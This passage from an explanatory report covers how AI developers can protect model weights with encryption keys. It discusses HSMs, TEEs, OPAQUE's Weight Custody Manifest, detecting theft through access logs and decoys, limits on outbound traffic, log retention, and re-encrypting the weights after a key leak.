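According to Thiergart and colleagues, current chips don't meet this standard, and even NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on a TEE in the processor. The draft covers only measures with long lead times, because developers have to negotiate with chip makers years ahead. It leaves many ordinary controls to existing government frameworks.

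The Cyber Safety Review Board conceded that traditional HSMs, too, may not be viable at some scales, but it still considered "isolated key storage with minimal key release" the right principle. For model weights, that principle supports keeping wrapping keys in HSMs, which then handle only small requests, and releasing data keys to as few programs as possible.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has been less specific. Its *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) recommends using TEEs, protecting cryptographic keys with hardware, and keeping a history of who accessed each model so that developers can look for anomalies, but it has no separate rule for the keys to model weights. The document, SP 800-239, is a first draft and is voluntary for private companies. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), expects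 that the final version could enter government procurement rules and private contracts, as earlier NIST publications have.

### OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest

Some customers now insist on running a developer's model on their own infrastructure. In September 2026, OPAQUE, which sells confidential computing, released a proposed open standard for this case, called the Weight Custody Manifest. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes it as a developer preview with a specification, a software kit and 91 public tests.

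The developer signs a list of conditions that the customer's machine must meet. A key broker then checks attestations from the processor, and from the GPU if the conditions require it. It releases the data key only if the attestations match the conditions. The exchange follows much the same steps as NVIDIA's key-release flow.

OPAQUE reports that it ran this exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds. Outsiders cannot confirm this with the public tests, which use synthetic evidence and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. The public demonstration cannot confirm it either, because it runs the broker and the customer's program together in one ordinary process with a placeholder key. Passing all 91 tests shows that the code follows its own rules, but not that a particular server protects a key.

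The developer can also withdraw access later, for instance if a machine no longer meets the conditions. That stops the broker from releasing the key again but does not affect a data key that someone has already copied out of the machine. As Pogorelec points out, a valid signature also does not show whether the key is authorised or was extracted from the hardware by an attacker. OPAQUE acknowledges the research on such attacks and does not claim to have solved the problem. The proposal is useful as a common format for release conditions, but it has the same weak point as existing key brokers.

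### Evidence outside the release log

A thief who decrypts weights offline leaves no record of the decryption in the release log. Obtaining the key and the files may still have left traces earlier.

| Record | What it can reveal | How a thief can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Key creation and import | A wrapping key that began outside the HSM | Copy a data key, whatever the origin of the wrapping key |
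| Exports, backups and restores | A second place where someone can use the key | Copy a data key from memory |
| Reads of the encrypted files | A copy of the files that no server needed | Keep the files from a normal load |
| Outbound traffic | A transfer as large as a model | Remove a drive, or copy from storage outside the monitored network |
| Decoy files and credentials | An intruder who opens or uses them | Leave them alone |

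Records of reads of the encrypted files are much more informative when a developer compares them with key releases. If 50 servers each load a model once in a week, the KMS logs 50 key releases, and the storage service should log 50 complete reads by the same servers. If the storage service also logs a 51st read, by an account that made no key request, someone may have taken the files to decrypt elsewhere.

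A read without a matching key release can have an innocent explanation, such as a failed load or a scheduled copy to another region. The developer has to match individual reads and releases because the total volume would be only 2% higher than expected, which interrupted downloads could easily explain. This comparison does not detect a host machine that keeps the files from a legitimate load.

Even RAND's lowest security level, SL1, includes a log of which account accessed the weights and when. At SL2, staff should also be able to add entries to the record of sensitive actions but not change existing ones.

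To catch forged logins, the Board recommended that an identity service record every token it issues and check that record when somebody presents the token. A forged token then fails even if its signature is valid, because the service has no record of issuing it. Google rebuilt its identity system to rely on tokens checked this way as far as possible. A developer could apply the same check to requests to its KMS, unless it depends on another company's identity service and cannot consult that service's records.

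### Limits on outbound traffic

At SL4, RAND asks for hardware that limits how much data can leave the place where the weights are stored, for example to 5% of the weights' size per year. For a 2 TB model, that is 100 GB per year, or about 3.2 KB per second. At that rate, copying out all the weights would take 20 years.

The real margin is smaller. RAND warns that models still work fairly well with their weights rounded to 4 bits each, and that a quarter of some models might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. If the 2 TB model uses 16 bits per weight, a rounded version is 500 GB and takes five years to copy. Copying a quarter of the rounded version takes 15 months.

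Encryption improves these odds for the developer. A thief has to decrypt the weights before rounding them, so one who plans to decrypt them elsewhere has to copy the encrypted files at full size. Copying a quarter of that data would take five years. The key is easy to copy, since its 32 bytes pass through the same connection in a hundredth of a second.

The limit protects only the files behind it. A thief with an escaped key could copy encrypted files from less secure storage at full speed, so the developer should put those files behind the limit too. Thiergart and colleagues recommend that developers move larger amounts of data on encrypted physical drives, but each drive holds another copy of the files and adds another key to account for.

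Some of RAND's experts considered these limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and severely harmful to legitimate use. Thiergart and colleagues side with the first group because a physical limit still holds when every other defence has failed and nobody has noticed the theft. They acknowledge that the limit works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to leave.

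### Decoys

A decoy is a file or login that no employee has a reason to touch, so any use of it is suspicious. At SL3, RAND suggests putting a fake copy of the weights on a poorly protected server and raising an alert if anyone opens it. Most employees should not know where the decoys are. RAND also reports that many experts consider decoys ineffective. A thief who already knows which files are real has no reason to open a fake one.

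A decoy login can sometimes detect a decryption that the release log does not record. The developer creates a cloud login with no permissions, puts it in a text file and encrypts that file under the same data key as the weights. No legitimate program uses the login, so an attempt to use it probably means that either the data key or the decrypted contents have escaped. This can work even if the thief decrypted the file on a disconnected laptop.

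A decoy login works only if the thief is curious or careless enough to try it. A disciplined thief would take only the weights, so the developer could not treat an unused decoy as evidence that the key was safe. But adding a decoy takes almost no effort, and putting a different login in each copy would also show the developer which copy the thief had opened.

### How long to keep the evidence

In Recommendation 5, the Board asks cloud companies to log all access to their identity systems and to any private keys stored in them, analyse those logs continuously, and keep logs for a key's active life plus at least two years. It suggests keeping some especially valuable logs for ten years or more.

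In the Microsoft case, roughly two years passed between the suspected theft and its discovery, so keeping logs for only two years could have been too short. Under the Board's rule, the two years would not have started, because Microsoft's services still accepted the key in 2023. Investigators would have had logs going back to the key's creation in 2016.

The rule fits data keys less well, because a stolen data key, unlike an expired signing key, remains useful to the thief. If a developer replaces its data keys every month and follows the two-year rule, it deletes each key's logs 25 months after creating the key. If a theft stayed hidden for 26 months, the logs would be gone by the time the developer discovered it.

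For weights, the retention period should therefore depend on how long a stolen copy would remain valuable or dangerous, and the ten-year figure is a better starting point. Storing the log of key releases for that long would cost little, since it contains only a few lines for each load of a model. The same period should apply to records of who opened crash dumps and HSM backups.

### Why a new wrapping key does not help

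Companies often respond to a suspected leak by rotating keys. With envelope encryption, this usually means replacing the wrapping key. As before, $M$ is the weights, $d$ the data key, $k$ the wrapping key, $C = E_d(M)$ the encrypted files and $c = E_k(d)$ the wrapped data key. Suppose that a thief copies $d$ from a server's memory on 3 March, and the developer rotates the wrapping key a week later:

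1. The HSM generates a new wrapping key, $k'$.
2. It unwraps the data key with the old one: $D_k(c) = d$.
3. It wraps the same data key under the new one: $c' = E_{k'}(d)$.
4. The developer deletes $c$ and destroys $k$.
5. On 20 March, the thief copies the encrypted files, which are still $C$, and calculates $D_d(C) = M$.

Rotation is quick because it changes only the 32 bytes around the data key, leaving the data key and the terabytes of files as they were. It cannot repair this kind of leak because the thief can still decrypt the files with the data key, without either wrapping key.

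Automatic rotation often leaves even $c$ unchanged. The KMS uses a new version of the wrapping key for new data keys but keeps the old version to open existing ones.

To shut the thief out of the stored files, the developer has to choose a new data key, $d'$, and encrypt the weights again:

$C' = E_{d'}(M)$ and $c' = E_{k'}(d')$.

The old data key cannot decrypt $C'$. If the wrapping key $k$ has escaped, the developer has to do this for every data key it ever wrapped under $k$, because the thief may have unwrapped any of them.

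### A full repair, in order

1. **Close the leak and preserve the logs.** A new key will escape in the same way if the cause remains. The developer should also withdraw any stolen logins at once.
2. **Find the affected data keys.** If one data key escaped from a server, the list starts with that key and any others the server held. If a wrapping key escaped, it includes every data key wrapped under it, even for retired models.
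3. **Find every file encrypted under those keys,** including backups, cached copies and snapshots of disks.
4. **Re-encrypt the weights.** An approved program, preferably in a TEE, decrypts them and encrypts them under a new data key, which a new wrapping key protects.
5. **Test the new files and switch the servers to them.** Until this works, the old files may be the only usable copy.
6. **Destroy the old encrypted files and the old wrapped data keys.**
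7. **Revoke the old keys.** The developer removes every permission to use them, then deletes them from the KMS and from HSM backups.

Computation is the easy part of re-encryption. At 5 GB per second, a server needs about 13 minutes to decrypt and re-encrypt a 2 TB copy of the weights, so it could process 20 copies one after another in under four and a half hours.

Finding the copies is harder and depends on records made before the leak. At SL2, RAND asks developers either to prevent unauthorised copies of the weights or to search their networks for them regularly. At SL3, the weights are kept in a few centrally managed places, at most 20 people can copy them, and several people have to approve each copy. A developer that follows these rules already has most of the list for the third step.

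Once a copy of a key has escaped, the developer needs to destroy the old files encrypted with it. Companies often dispose of encrypted data by deleting only the key, because nobody can read the files without it, but this fails if someone else has a copy. If the developer deletes its own copy and forgets an old backup of the files, the thief may be the only person who can still read that backup.

Revocation works only on systems that check whether a key is still acceptable, so its value depends on the type of key that escaped.

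| Escaped key | What stops further use | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Data key | Re-encrypting the files and destroying the old ones | Any old encrypted files the thief has |
| Wrapping key | Replacing it and every data key under it, then re-encrypting | Any old encrypted files whose wrapped data keys the thief has |
| Credential-signing key | Making every service reject its signatures | Data keys that the KMS released to forged logins |
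| Attestation key | Revoking its certificate and making every verifier check for that | Data keys that the KMS released to forged TEEs |

In the last two cases, the developer should also treat every data key released to a suspicious request as escaped, and start the repair of those keys at the second step.

### Files that the thief already has

None of these steps changes a file on the thief's own drive. The thief has $C$ and $d$, and can still compute $D_d(C) = M$ whatever the developer does to its keys, its policies or its own copies, even if it withdraws the model from service.

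By 2024, RAND knew of at least one leading model whose weights had leaked for good, and of a second leak that might also count. The sources it cites are about Meta's language model and a model from the French company Mistral. Neither leak was a theft of encryption keys, but the outcome is the same once somebody has readable weights.

Re-encryption therefore helps only if it happens before the thief has both the key and the matching files. If a thief copies the key in March and reaches the storage in July, re-encryption in May prevents the theft. Re-encryption in May is too late if the thief had already copied the files in January. The developer often will not know which happened, but it should re-encrypt anyway because another thief may obtain the same key later.

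A developer can also re-encrypt on a schedule, without waiting for signs of a leak. If it does so every month and destroys the old files each time, a thief who copies a data key on a random day has about 15 days on average to get the files that key decrypts. With a yearly schedule, the average is six months. Each round adds risk and work, because another program handles the readable weights and another set of old files needs destroying. A monthly schedule seems worthwhile for a model that runs in TEEs at a few well-documented sites. If there are forgotten copies in many places, the developer should first make an inventory of them.

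### What developers have published about their own keys

The joint paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic is the most specific public document from a frontier developer, but it describes a research design, not the keys that protect Anthropic's Claude models in daily use.

Anthropic's deputy head of information security and OpenAI's head of information security also contributed to the SL5 draft. Thiergart and colleagues thank both by name but add that neither necessarily endorses everything in it. The draft does not say which of its controls, if any, companies have adopted.

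RAND notes that several developers have published policies that tie security requirements to a model's capabilities. A commitment to a level of security still leaves open how a developer handles its keys. Neither the joint paper nor the RAND and SL5 documents answer the following questions for any named developer's working keys:

- Did an HSM generate the wrapping keys, and has any of them ever been exportable?
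- How many models or copies does each wrapping key protect?
- Who can restore a backup of the HSM?
- Has the developer ever re-encrypted its weights after a suspected leak?

Developers have good reasons to keep some of this information private. RAND accepts that they hold security details they cannot responsibly share with outsiders, and a thief could use a list of the people who can restore a backup to choose targets. The origin of a key is much less sensitive. A developer could give an auditor an HSM-signed statement that its wrapping key was generated in the device and has never been extractable, without helping a thief obtain the key.
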